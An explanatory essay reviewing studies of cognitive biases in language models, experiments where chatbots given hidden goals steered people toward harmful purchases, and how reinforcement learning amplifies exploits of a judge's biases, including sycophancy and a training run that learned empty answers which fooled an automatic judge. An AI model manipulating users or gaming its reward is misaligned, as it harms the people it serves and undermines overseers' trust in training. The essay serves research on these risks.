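Researchers usually ask a model the same question twice, with and without the element that causes the bias in people. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues did this for 30 biases in 20 models, using 30,000 tests about business decisions. In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager and picks what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service on social media, from eleven options between 0% and 100%. The second version opens with an extra question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

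For most biases, the score is

k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ is the number of the option chosen without the biasing element and a₂ the number chosen with it. The constant k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction the bias predicts for people. A move from option 8 to option 4 scores 0.5, but so does a move from option 2 to option 1, so the scores are only a rough guide to size.

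The 20 models averaged 0.39 on anchoring and 0.41 on framing. More capable models were not reliably less biased. GPT-4o scored 0.60 on anchoring, compared with 0.35 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.15, but it also failed to choose any option in a third of all its tests. The average for status quo bias was clearly negative, meaning that the models, unlike people, tended to prefer change.

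A model could take the 87% in the marketing example as a hint from the person asking, and following a hint isn't obviously a mistake. Valencia-Clavijo avoided this problem by presenting the number as the result of a spinner or a similar game. He also read the probability each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100% and used these to calculate its average answer, rather than collecting single answers. Raising the number from 10 to 65 raised the typical estimate by 7.17 percentage points. The difference in the original human experiment was 20 points, but that came from a single question, which the 7.17-point figure doesn't include.

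His six models included GPT-2, a 2019 model that could hardly have explained anchoring reliably. Its estimates also mostly moved towards the higher number, so a model evidently doesn't need to know about anchoring to show it.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 on a wider mix of tasks. On judgment questions from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, the biasing element moved answers by an average of 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. That average covers several biases, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. The order of the options had a much larger effect. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance.

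### Newer models

It is unclear whether anchoring has weakened. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated price negotiations and found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, were less prone to anchoring. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also used simulated negotiations, including 100 between copies of the same model, and found that anchoring remained strong in the frontier models of the time.

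Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly, using 30 questions from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. The study compared reasoning models with similar models that answered immediately, which in two of the four model families were the same models with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models were no less biased, and none became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. Anchoring remained strong in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the extra reasoning was often short. GPT-5.1 used about 118 tokens (words or word fragments) however many it was allowed, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

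Framing is a better candidate for a bias that has shrunk. Zhang and Ma did not find it in the DeepSeek models they tested, and Kraishan cites Knipper and colleagues, who found that two reasoning models resisted framing but did not become comparably resistant to other biases. Kraishan also found that all seven models tested leaned in the opposite direction from humans on framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment, reliably so for framing.

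That may be an artifact of the scoring. Malberg and colleagues' usual formula subtracts the answer with the biasing element from the answer without it. Kraishan's formula subtracts in the opposite order but uses the benchmark's values of k unchanged. Unless something else in the scoring compensates, some ordinary biases would be scored as reversals. The sizes of the shifts would still be correct, and they show that the answers continued to depend on wording that should have made no difference.

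*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tests the newest models. Each model had to answer a question about a fictional world by searching a small set of documents and opening the ones it wanted, with three actions in all. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of the two non-neutral documents and counted how often the model adopted the wrong answer. This measures anchoring on the first piece of evidence rather than on a number. In a separate test that allowed eight actions, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table gives the effects for six of the ten models, in percentage points.

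| Model | More wrong answers with the wrong document first | The same, with all evidence supplied in full | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 34.0 |

A test that supplied all the evidence at once would have suggested that most of these models no longer showed the effect. The models' errors also had different causes. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials, but it never adopted the wrong answer after opening it, so its errors came mostly from ending the search too early. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of those. Its errors were closer to a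 failure to act on available knowledge, although opening a document doesn't prove that the model recognized it as the better evidence.

### Warning a model about a bias

If models fail to apply what they know because nothing prompts them to, a reminder should help. *Could you be wrong* (2025) makes roughly this argument. A model can evaluate information only once it is in the conversation, so a prompt that gets the model to state what it knows lets the model evaluate it.

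Reminders have had mixed results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to ignore the anchor or to reason step by step. Huang and colleagues found that debiasing prompts made the choice of an option less dependent on its position, by 40.5 points on a scale where 100 means complete independence. On judgment questions, the same approach lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Both figures compare a neutral prompt with a biased one, so part of the 40.5-point improvement may come from the biased prompt increasing the dependence on position.

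One plausible reason for the difference is that a model warned about position can respond by judging each option as if it stood elsewhere in the list. A warning about anchoring doesn't include the estimate the model would have made without the number, so the model has to guess how far to correct and can easily correct too much.

In Kraishan's experiment, telling the model to restate every number in the question before answering lowered anchoring on all five anchoring questions, which extra reasoning had not done. With so few questions, the result falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction doesn't mention bias, so any effect it has doesn't come from reminding the model of psychology.

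Instructions can also change a model's behavior without improving its answers. Xiao and Yu told models to look for evidence against the suggested answer or to read both sides. In some cases, the models opened more of the opposing documents but answered less accurately.

Huang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two of their models, using pairs of prompts that described the same mental shortcut, one recommending it and the other warning against it. A simple classifier could identify which prompt a model had received based on this activity, with 97.8% accuracy on average. Directly adjusting the activity cut the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%, though in Qwen it could also lower performance on other tasks by up to 19 points. The distinction between recommendation and warning was therefore present in the models' internal activity and connected to their behavior, but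 written warnings did not reliably improve their judgments.

### Where the biases come from

A model could acquire anchoring during pretraining, when it learns to predict text, or during instruction tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers. An earlier study by Itzhak and others found that instruction tuning strengthened several biases, which made it seem the more likely source.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether biases come from pretraining or from the examples used in finetuning. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of examples and on the other model's set, using three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models finetuned on the same examples should have similar biases if the biases came from the examples, while models built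 from the same pretrained model should have similar biases, whatever the examples, if they came from pretraining.

Pretraining mattered more than the tuning examples. Itzhak and colleagues compared the groupings by silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping them by tuning examples scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. But even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a good deal.

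Instruction tuning still had large effects. Itzhak and colleagues measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, tuning with the original examples moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most models built on T5 still had positive scores, and most built on OLMo still had negative ones. The pretrained model seems to have determined the direction of the bias that appeared after tuning. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also didn't set out to test feedback training, which might affect biases differently.

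If anchoring comes mainly from pretraining, a model learns to show the bias at the same stage as it learns to define it. It could still pick up the habit separately from the definition, as it could with the phrase "experts agree". Training on millions of pages where one price, forecast or score follows another could teach the model to keep its numbers close to earlier ones in the text.

### Right reasoning, wrong button

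In the experiments so far, the model does not spell out what it knows about the bias. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had a model write out the right method, apply it and then act, so that they could compare its reasoning with its action in the same response. They call a mismatch between the two the knowing-doing gap. The task, which involves no human raters, is a game with several colored buttons, each giving random rewards around its own fixed but unknown average. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible.

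A good player has to balance pressing the button with the best average reward so far against trying others that may turn out better. A standard method, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks with each press of that button. In one worked example by Schmied and colleagues, the bonus is √(1/n) after n presses. A green button with an average of 0.54 after four presses scores 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04, and a red one with an average of 1.13 after three presses scores 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71, so the player presses red. An untried button gets an infinite score, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

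Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. They counted the reasoning as correct if it ranked the right button first, even when the arithmetic was slightly off. By that standard, 87% of the reasoning was correct, but in those cases the model pressed the best button only 21% of the time. It made the greedy choice 58% of the time, pressing the button with the highest value among those it had already tried. These figures are from the results section. The greedy share is 64% in the introduction, and the share of correct reasoning is 89% in an appendix. The paper doesn't explain these differences, but they don't affect the conclusion.

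Schmied and colleagues count a choice as greedy only if it was not also the best one. Once the model has tried every button, the greedy choice and the best choice are always the same, so every greedy error must have happened while at least one button was untried. The model had worked out that it should press a new button, but it pressed one it had already tried. Difficult arithmetic can't be the reason, because choosing an untried button is the easiest step in the method.

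The models also favored familiar buttons when they played without having to write out UCB. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, Gemma 2 27B tried only 65% of the buttons on average, and the 2B version tried 40%. The 2B model also tended to repeat whichever button filled the record of past presses. It chose that button 96% of the time regardless of the payout, compared with 14% for the 27B model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that such copying comes from pretraining.

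### Training the gap away

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. At each step, the model wrote a short piece of reasoning and named a button. The payout was the reward, so training reinforced the reasoning and the choice together. The training included the usual penalty for moving far from the starting policy and a second penalty for responses that named no valid button. The games came from a pool of 512 with different payouts, so the model couldn't simply memorize the best button.

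After 30,000 updates, both models lost less compared with ideal play. The share of buttons that the 2B model tried fell at first but ended 12 percentage points higher. When the record contained few repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. Adding a bonus point for each new button tried raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%, so training on payouts alone had left much room for improvement.

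The abstract describes this as narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence is indirect. Schmied and colleagues measured the gap in the 27B model but trained the two smaller ones. The trained models played better, as one would expect if they acted on their reasoning more often, but they may also have reasoned better.

Written reasoning made a large difference during training. Without it, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained model with it. But when Schmied and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate an expert player, it did about as well as the expert whether or not the examples included reasoning. Reasoning seems to have helped the model find good moves, and it mattered much less when the examples supplied them. Raters don't give a model examples of well-made exploits, so feedback training is more like the case where the model had to find good moves itself.

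Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and the same experiment on a current model might come out differently. In a related test, Xiao and Yu gave models either a record of ten fruitless search steps or an equally long neutral record. Compared with the neutral record, the fruitless one reduced the likelihood of switching to a productive strategy by 15 percentage points for Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Staying with a familiar strategy is still a measurable weakness in these much stronger models, but the test doesn't establish whether they knew they should switch.

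### Using its own reaction as a guide

A model that shares its raters' biases might be able to use its own reactions to predict theirs. For the question about what to pay for a logo, a model might draft two answers that both recommend $800, one of which first mentions agencies charging $5,000. If it finds the recommendation in that answer more reasonable, it has learned something about how a rater may react without using any psychology. It could do this even if it wrongly believed that people are rational. When a copy of the model serves as the judge in training, its reaction directly affects the reward.

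This works only as far as the model's reactions resemble the rater's. With anchoring, both at least shift in the same direction. With status quo bias, the models Malberg and colleagues tested leaned towards change, so a model that relied on its own reaction would misjudge raters who prefer the status quo. Reactions also depend on knowledge of the subject. The digital twins asked about African countries in the United Nations ignored the anchor because they knew the answer. A rater who has never bought a logo is probably easier to anchor than a model that has read thousands of price lists, so the model's own reaction would be least informative about the raters who are easiest to anchor.

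None of these experiments shows a model using its reaction in this way, and a model may not detect the reaction. Kraishan cites research in which reasoning models usually did not mention the hints that had swayed their answers.

The other reading is that what models know doesn't determine what they do. Anchoring persists and warnings have mixed results, which fits this reading but is weak evidence about whether models exploit biases. A real estate agent may pay too much for her own house because of a high asking price and still be very good at setting asking prices for clients. She can use an anchor just by naming a number, but to resist one she has to work out what she would have offered without it.

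The button game is stronger evidence because the model stated the right action and then took a different one. It supports the second reading for models before feedback training. But as with default neglect, such a gap between knowledge and action would do little to protect raters once training began, because training can easily reinforce an exploit that appears 21% of the time.

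## Using a bias when asked and when not asked

Feedback training starts from what a model writes when nobody has told it to influence anyone, whereas most trials with human participants measure how much a model influences people when it is told to. The participants in these trials made choices or stated opinions, and none of them scored responses for training. If a model can steer people on request but rarely does so unasked, training would have to change how often it does so, but wouldn't have to teach it how.

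### Steering people on instruction

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people talk to GPT-4o about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as criticism at work. Each scenario had four options, one suitable and three harmful. One harmful tracker had a low initial price but a subscription that would eventually take the buyer over budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

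The chatbot had one of three sets of instructions. The first was neutral and instructed it to help the user. The second gave it a hidden goal of steering the user to a particular harmful option, and promised it 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the suitable one. The third had the same hidden goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, including charm, guilt trips and urgency.

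With the neutral chatbot, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of financial decisions and 12.8% of emotional ones. With the hidden goal alone, they did so in 61.4% and 42.3%, and with the goal and the list in 59.6% and 41.5%. (The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but the reported effect size, a Cohen's h of 0.68, fits the figures used here.)

The list of tactics made no detectable difference, but with only about 40 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Besides its goal, the version without the list had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities and to choose a strategy before replying, so it may have come up with many of the same tactics itself. Sabour and colleagues report how often each tactic appeared, but only for the version with the list.

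The list may have made the steering easier to spot. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the version with only the goal and 0% for the neutral version.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared similar instructions on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, in a much larger trial. It reports nine studies run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were a public policy, a choice between two investment funds and a choice between two food supplements. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 and then chatted with a model that argued for one side. A comparison group read cards whose arguments favored one side.

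Both versions of the model had a hidden goal. One had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, and the other had instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The researchers tracked eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about a person's sources, and sowing doubt about their own perception.

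Participants who began neutral or on the model's side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Those who began on the other side counted as flipping their view if they crossed the midpoint. The table shows the percentage who did so, calculated from the published results.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model with a goal and named tactics |
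|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy, flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Finance, strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance, flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health, strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health, flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 |

Akbulut and colleagues also measured two actions for each topic, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. Together with the belief measures, this gave twelve comparisons between the two versions of the model. The version with named tactics did at least slightly better in all twelve, but the difference was statistically significant in only three: strengthened views on finance, and both belief measures on health.

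On health, the model with only a goal oddly did worse than the cards. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and the researchers suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The named tactics may have helped there mainly by making the model less dull. Only one version is described as having been told not to deceive people, so the two versions may have differed in more than the list of tactics. Naming the tactics probably helped a little overall, but even that is hard to attribute to the tactics themselves.

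The policy conversations give the best evidence on this point, because the researchers had a language model count the tactics in them. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses from the version given named tactics and in 8.8% from the version given only a goal. If the second version had used the same tactics without being given them, the two rates should have been similar. Although the first version used tactics more often, it wasn't significantly more persuasive on any of the four policy measures, so most of the persuasion must have come from something other than the tactics.

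Some of the tactics may have backfired. People's views changed less in conversations that used appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned an out-group or sowed doubt about sources. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to fear because someone isn't being persuaded.

Few of these tactics are textbook cognitive biases, though conformity and scarcity come closest. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a chatbot presented one option as the status quo. As in the experiment by Pilli and Nallur, this shifted people's choices in most scenarios but not in an investment problem. Because the framing was part of the experimental design, the trial shows that a chatbot can trigger the bias, but not that a model would do so on its own.

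### Technique against plain information

If tactics account for so little of the effect, ordinary argument may account for most of it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They measured persuasion as the difference in agreement on a 100-point scale between people who had talked to a persuasive model and people who had not.

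Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Another told it to present many facts and pieces of evidence. Others prescribed a technique:

- moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values
- deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing
- storytelling
- social norms, which means showing that other people agree, especially similar or important ones
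- the rhetoric of parliamentary debates

The last instruction described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.34 points and the information instruction by 10.60, or 27% more. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Two psychological techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did significantly worse than the basic instruction, which prescribed no technique. One possible reason is that following a technique left the model less room for arguments. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

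Some listeners may have been persuaded by the number of claims they heard, not just by good evidence. Under the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Nobody can check 25 claims in a conversation that lasts about nine minutes. Taking the number of claims as a sign of a strong case would itself be a bias, closely related to the authority effect.

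The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary information instruction but was not significantly more persuasive. The trial did not test whether people weighed the facts or just noticed how many there were.

Restrictions on how a model persuades can also reduce its effect on purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose the sponsored products a chatbot promoted 55.5% of the time, even when the researchers had warned them about the promotion and labeled the products. When the chatbot was instead told to conceal its persuasive intent, the figure was 40.7%, so concealment evidently reduced its effect more than the warning and labels did.

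### What models do unasked

None of these trials measured how often the model used the tactics when it was simply answering questions. The closest comparison comes from conversations simulated by Akbulut and colleagues, in which a second language model played the participant. Gemini 3 Pro used at least one of the eight tactics in 64.5% of its responses when it was given a goal and named tactics, in 22.3% when it was given only a goal, and in 1.9% when it was told to help the participant reach a decision.

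The first two rates are more than twice as high as those in conversations with real people. If the third is inflated to the same degree, the true figure would be below 1%. The third rate may also consist largely of counting errors. The language model that counted the tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones. If it wrongly flagged one response in fifty, it would report a rate of 2% for a model that never used a tactic. Sowing doubt about a person's sources was relatively more common in the helpful condition than in the other two, and some of that could be sensible advice not to trust a weak source.

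Other counts are much higher. *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 models for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that work against the user. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and all are now several generations old. On average, 48% of the conversations contained the pattern being tested. The rate ranged from 13% for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, to 79% for sneaking, here meaning changing the meaning of a text while rewording it. But the benchmark's prompts were designed to elicit these patterns, so its rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Its categories also overlap only slightly with the eight tactics, and few correspond to a cognitive bias.

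Summaries are a better place to look for unprompted framing because they can be compared with their source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini classified each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases on average. For reviews, the rate was between 14.5% and 16% for three models and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini.

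The researchers also split each source into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was closer to the opening than to the middle by more than a set margin. They counted this as stressing the beginning, which could lead readers to give it too much weight. Some of these summaries may be good, since many reviewers put their verdict first.

### An altered frame and an aimed one

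A summary that changes the tone of its source can mislead a reader even if nothing in the model's training or instructions favored the change. A model that had learned to exploit tone should change it mostly in the direction that raises its score, so the direction of the changes is better evidence of exploitation than their number.

Alessa and colleagues published the share of summaries that moved between each pair of categories, in each direction. Adding these up shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo made reviews more positive in 7.9% of cases and more negative in 8.1%. The two Llama models were also fairly balanced, with 6.5% more positive and 8.0% more negative for one, and 7.6% and 7.3% for the other. Phi-3-mini leaned clearly towards the negative, mostly by turning positive reviews into neutral summaries. On news interviews, all four models made the text more positive slightly more often than more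 negative.

This looks much more like loss of detail than an attempt to please or sell. When a model compresses a long review with both praise and complaints into three sentences, the summary can come out positive or negative. The classifier's errors would also add changes in both directions. Complete reversals between positive and negative were rare, at no more than 2.2% in either direction for any model.

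Alessa and colleagues also told the models to be unbiased, to keep the sentiment of the text and to avoid "framing bias". For one Llama model, framing changes then fell slightly on news interviews, from 21.9% to 21.0%, and rose slightly on reviews, from 14.5% to 15.2%. A model that was choosing its frames deliberately could presumably have stopped when told to. The share of that model's review summaries that stressed the beginning rose from 7.0% to 22.9%, despite an instruction not to leave out any part of the text.

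Changes that a model makes without aiming to influence readers can still affect them. A revised version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, the researchers acknowledged that the scenario was low-stakes. The result measures the effect on readers, which can be large whether or not training favored it.

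### How much is left for training

The starting policy already produces plenty of examples of framing for training to reinforce. About 8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries of reviews were more positive than their sources. If raters slightly prefer upbeat summaries, training could reinforce these even if the model knew nothing about the framing effect, just as it could reinforce "experts agree".

Deliberate tactics are much rarer at the start. With δ again standing for how much a behavior raises the score, the formula used earlier for the $5,000 figure implies that the training needed to raise the behavior's rate from p₀ to p₁ is proportional to

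[F(p₁) − F(p₀)] / δ, where F(p) = 2 ln(p / (1 − p)) + 1 / (1 − p) − 1 / p.

Raising the rate of use from 1.9% to 64.5%, the lowest and highest rates in the simulated conversations, takes 62/δ units of training. Nearly nine-tenths of that training, about 54/δ units, is needed to reach 22.3%, the rate for a model with only a goal. Real training algorithms often rescale scores in ways that shorten this early phase.

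A model that reasons before it answers might skip much of that phase. If it decided in its reasoning to aim for a high rating, it would have given itself a goal, and it might start out using tactics at a rate closer to 22.3% than to 1.9%. This is a guess, because Akbulut and colleagues did not test it and a high rating is a different goal from changing someone's mind. If the guess is right, knowing about its situation could speed up the model's training more than knowing about any particular bias.

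All of this assumes that δ is positive, which is far from certain for psychological tactics. In Sabour and colleagues' study, participants were less likely to find the chatbot helpful when it had the list of tactics. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% found the neutral version helpful, compared with 86.8% for the version with a hidden goal and 78.9% for the version with both a hidden goal and the list. Raters like these would tend to discourage the tactics. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, participants found the two versions of Gemini equally helpful on policy, but rated the one with named tactics slightly higher on finance and health.

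Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing what a reward for influence would favor. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each response would change a person's opinion. They then had language models write at least 12 responses at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points. The selected responses contained about 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points.

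The same selection added only about 0.6 points for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform responses, which gives the reward model less to choose from. A developer who trained a model on such a signal would at first have the same limited choice of responses, even if the model could use a tactic well when asked.

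## How reinforcement learning finds a judge's bias

Suppose a reward model scores answers slightly higher when they include a needless "experts agree". In a simple case, a formula gives the phrase's eventual frequency from the size of the bonus, the starting frequency and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. But a training run may never reach that frequency if the model hardly ever produces the phrase. Most of the experimental evidence on this effect comes from automatic judges, which have flaws of their own, rather than from human raters.

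### How far a small preference can push an exploit

Suppose two versions of the answer about rinsing rice are identical except that one includes "experts agree". The starting policy writes the version with the phrase with probability p₀, and training can change that probability to p. If the phrase raises the score by Δ, using it with probability p adds pΔ to the average score.

The usual penalty for leaving the starting policy is a constant β multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. With only two versions, the divergence is

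p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)).

It is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as they move apart. The best policy makes pΔ minus the penalty as large as possible. At that point, a tiny increase in p adds as much to the penalty as to the score, so

Δ = β [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))].

Rearranging this gives

p / (1 − p) = e^(Δ/β) × p₀ / (1 − p₀).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(Δ/β). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the formula for any number of responses, though its β is the inverse of the one used here.

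Developers commonly get the scores from raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each response a score r and assumes that raters prefer response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The difference between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first, so when the scores are equal, raters choose each response 50% of the time. If they choose the version with "experts agree" 56% of the time, the difference, Δ, is ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24.

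A preference of 56% is probably high for a single phrase. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared and found that none of 23 features changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. They give no figure for appeals to authority. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the reward for another feature, agreeing with the user, varies between datasets.

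The table shows how common the phrase would be under the best policy if Δ is 0.24. The values of β are only illustrations.

| Share of answers with the phrase at the start | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Best policy, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 11% |
| 1% | 10% | 56% |
| 2% | 19% | 72% |

Halving the penalty has a large effect because β is in the exponent. Training multiplies the odds by about 11 at β = 0.1 and by about 124 at β = 0.05. If raters chose the phrase only 53% of the time instead of 56%, training at β = 0.05 would still multiply the odds by about 11.

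Real answers with and without an exploit also differ in other ways, and some score much higher than others. In the general version, training multiplies the odds of the exploit by the ratio of two averages of e^(r/β), one over the responses with the exploit and one over those without it. When β is small, a few responses with extremely high scores can dominate these averages. Shapira and colleagues also show that responses with the exploit can have a lower average score even if raters prefer them in most comparisons. This can happen when raters mildly prefer most of these responses but strongly reject a few.

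Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward scores predict the direction of the change. They used factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then drew increasing numbers of ordinary responses and kept the one with the highest score. Agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model favored it and less common on the others. This supports the predicted direction of the effect but not its exact size, which the formula gives only for a perfectly optimized policy.

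### Training has to sample the exploit

In the formula, any exploit with a probability above zero eventually benefits from its reward. In practice, training can reinforce only the exploits that appear in a limited sample of responses. Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, often eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This gives the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

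If all eight responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

With 32 prompts and eight responses to each, one training step uses 256 responses. An exploit that appears in 1% of responses has a 92% chance of turning up at least once in a step. At 0.1% the chance is 23%, and at 0.01% it is under 3%.

A judge can therefore have serious flaws that training never exploits. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) makes this point about attacks that use a judge's internal calculations to search for text that fools it. These attacks produce strings so improbable that, in practice, a model in training would never write them. The paper looks instead for short sequences that a model could plausibly write. Appeals to authority and convenient numbers are clearly plausible, since people write them all the time.

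### Thinking of a tactic and carrying it out

For a tactic that a model uses deliberately, one can split the propensity into two parts:

propensity = chance of thinking of the tactic × chance of then carrying it out.

This is a way to organize the question. It does not come from the experiments below, none of which measured the two parts separately.

In the example of what to pay for a logo, suppose that in 2% of its answers a model thinks of mentioning agencies that charge $5,000, and that it mentions them in 5% of those cases. Its propensity is then 0.1%. Knowledge of anchoring could make the idea come up ten times as often, which would raise the propensity to 1% if the model stayed equally willing to use it. The knowledge could also change how often the model acts on the idea, since a model that expected people to ignore an irrelevant number might include it after learning that they respond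 to it.

Knowledge may also change neither how often the model thinks of the tactic nor how readily it uses it. A definition that doesn't come to mind while the model answers a question about logos has no effect on the answer. Knowledge could even raise one and lower the other. A model trained to avoid manipulation might think of the tactic ten times as often but, recognizing it as manipulative, use it a tenth as readily, which would leave its propensity at 0.1%.

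Phrases like "experts agree" don't fit this scheme well, because a model can also write them out of habit, which adds to the propensity separately.

### Exploits that nobody planted

Models have learned to exploit automatic judges during training without researchers showing them how. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploit discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was supposed to compare the model's answers with reference answers. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them, but the judge kept marking them correct.

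Zhao and colleagues then tested such empty responses on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer in 67% to 91% of cases, depending on the set, and a single colon in 49% to 91%. GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" in up to 29% of cases. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models wrongly accepted more of these responses than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones.

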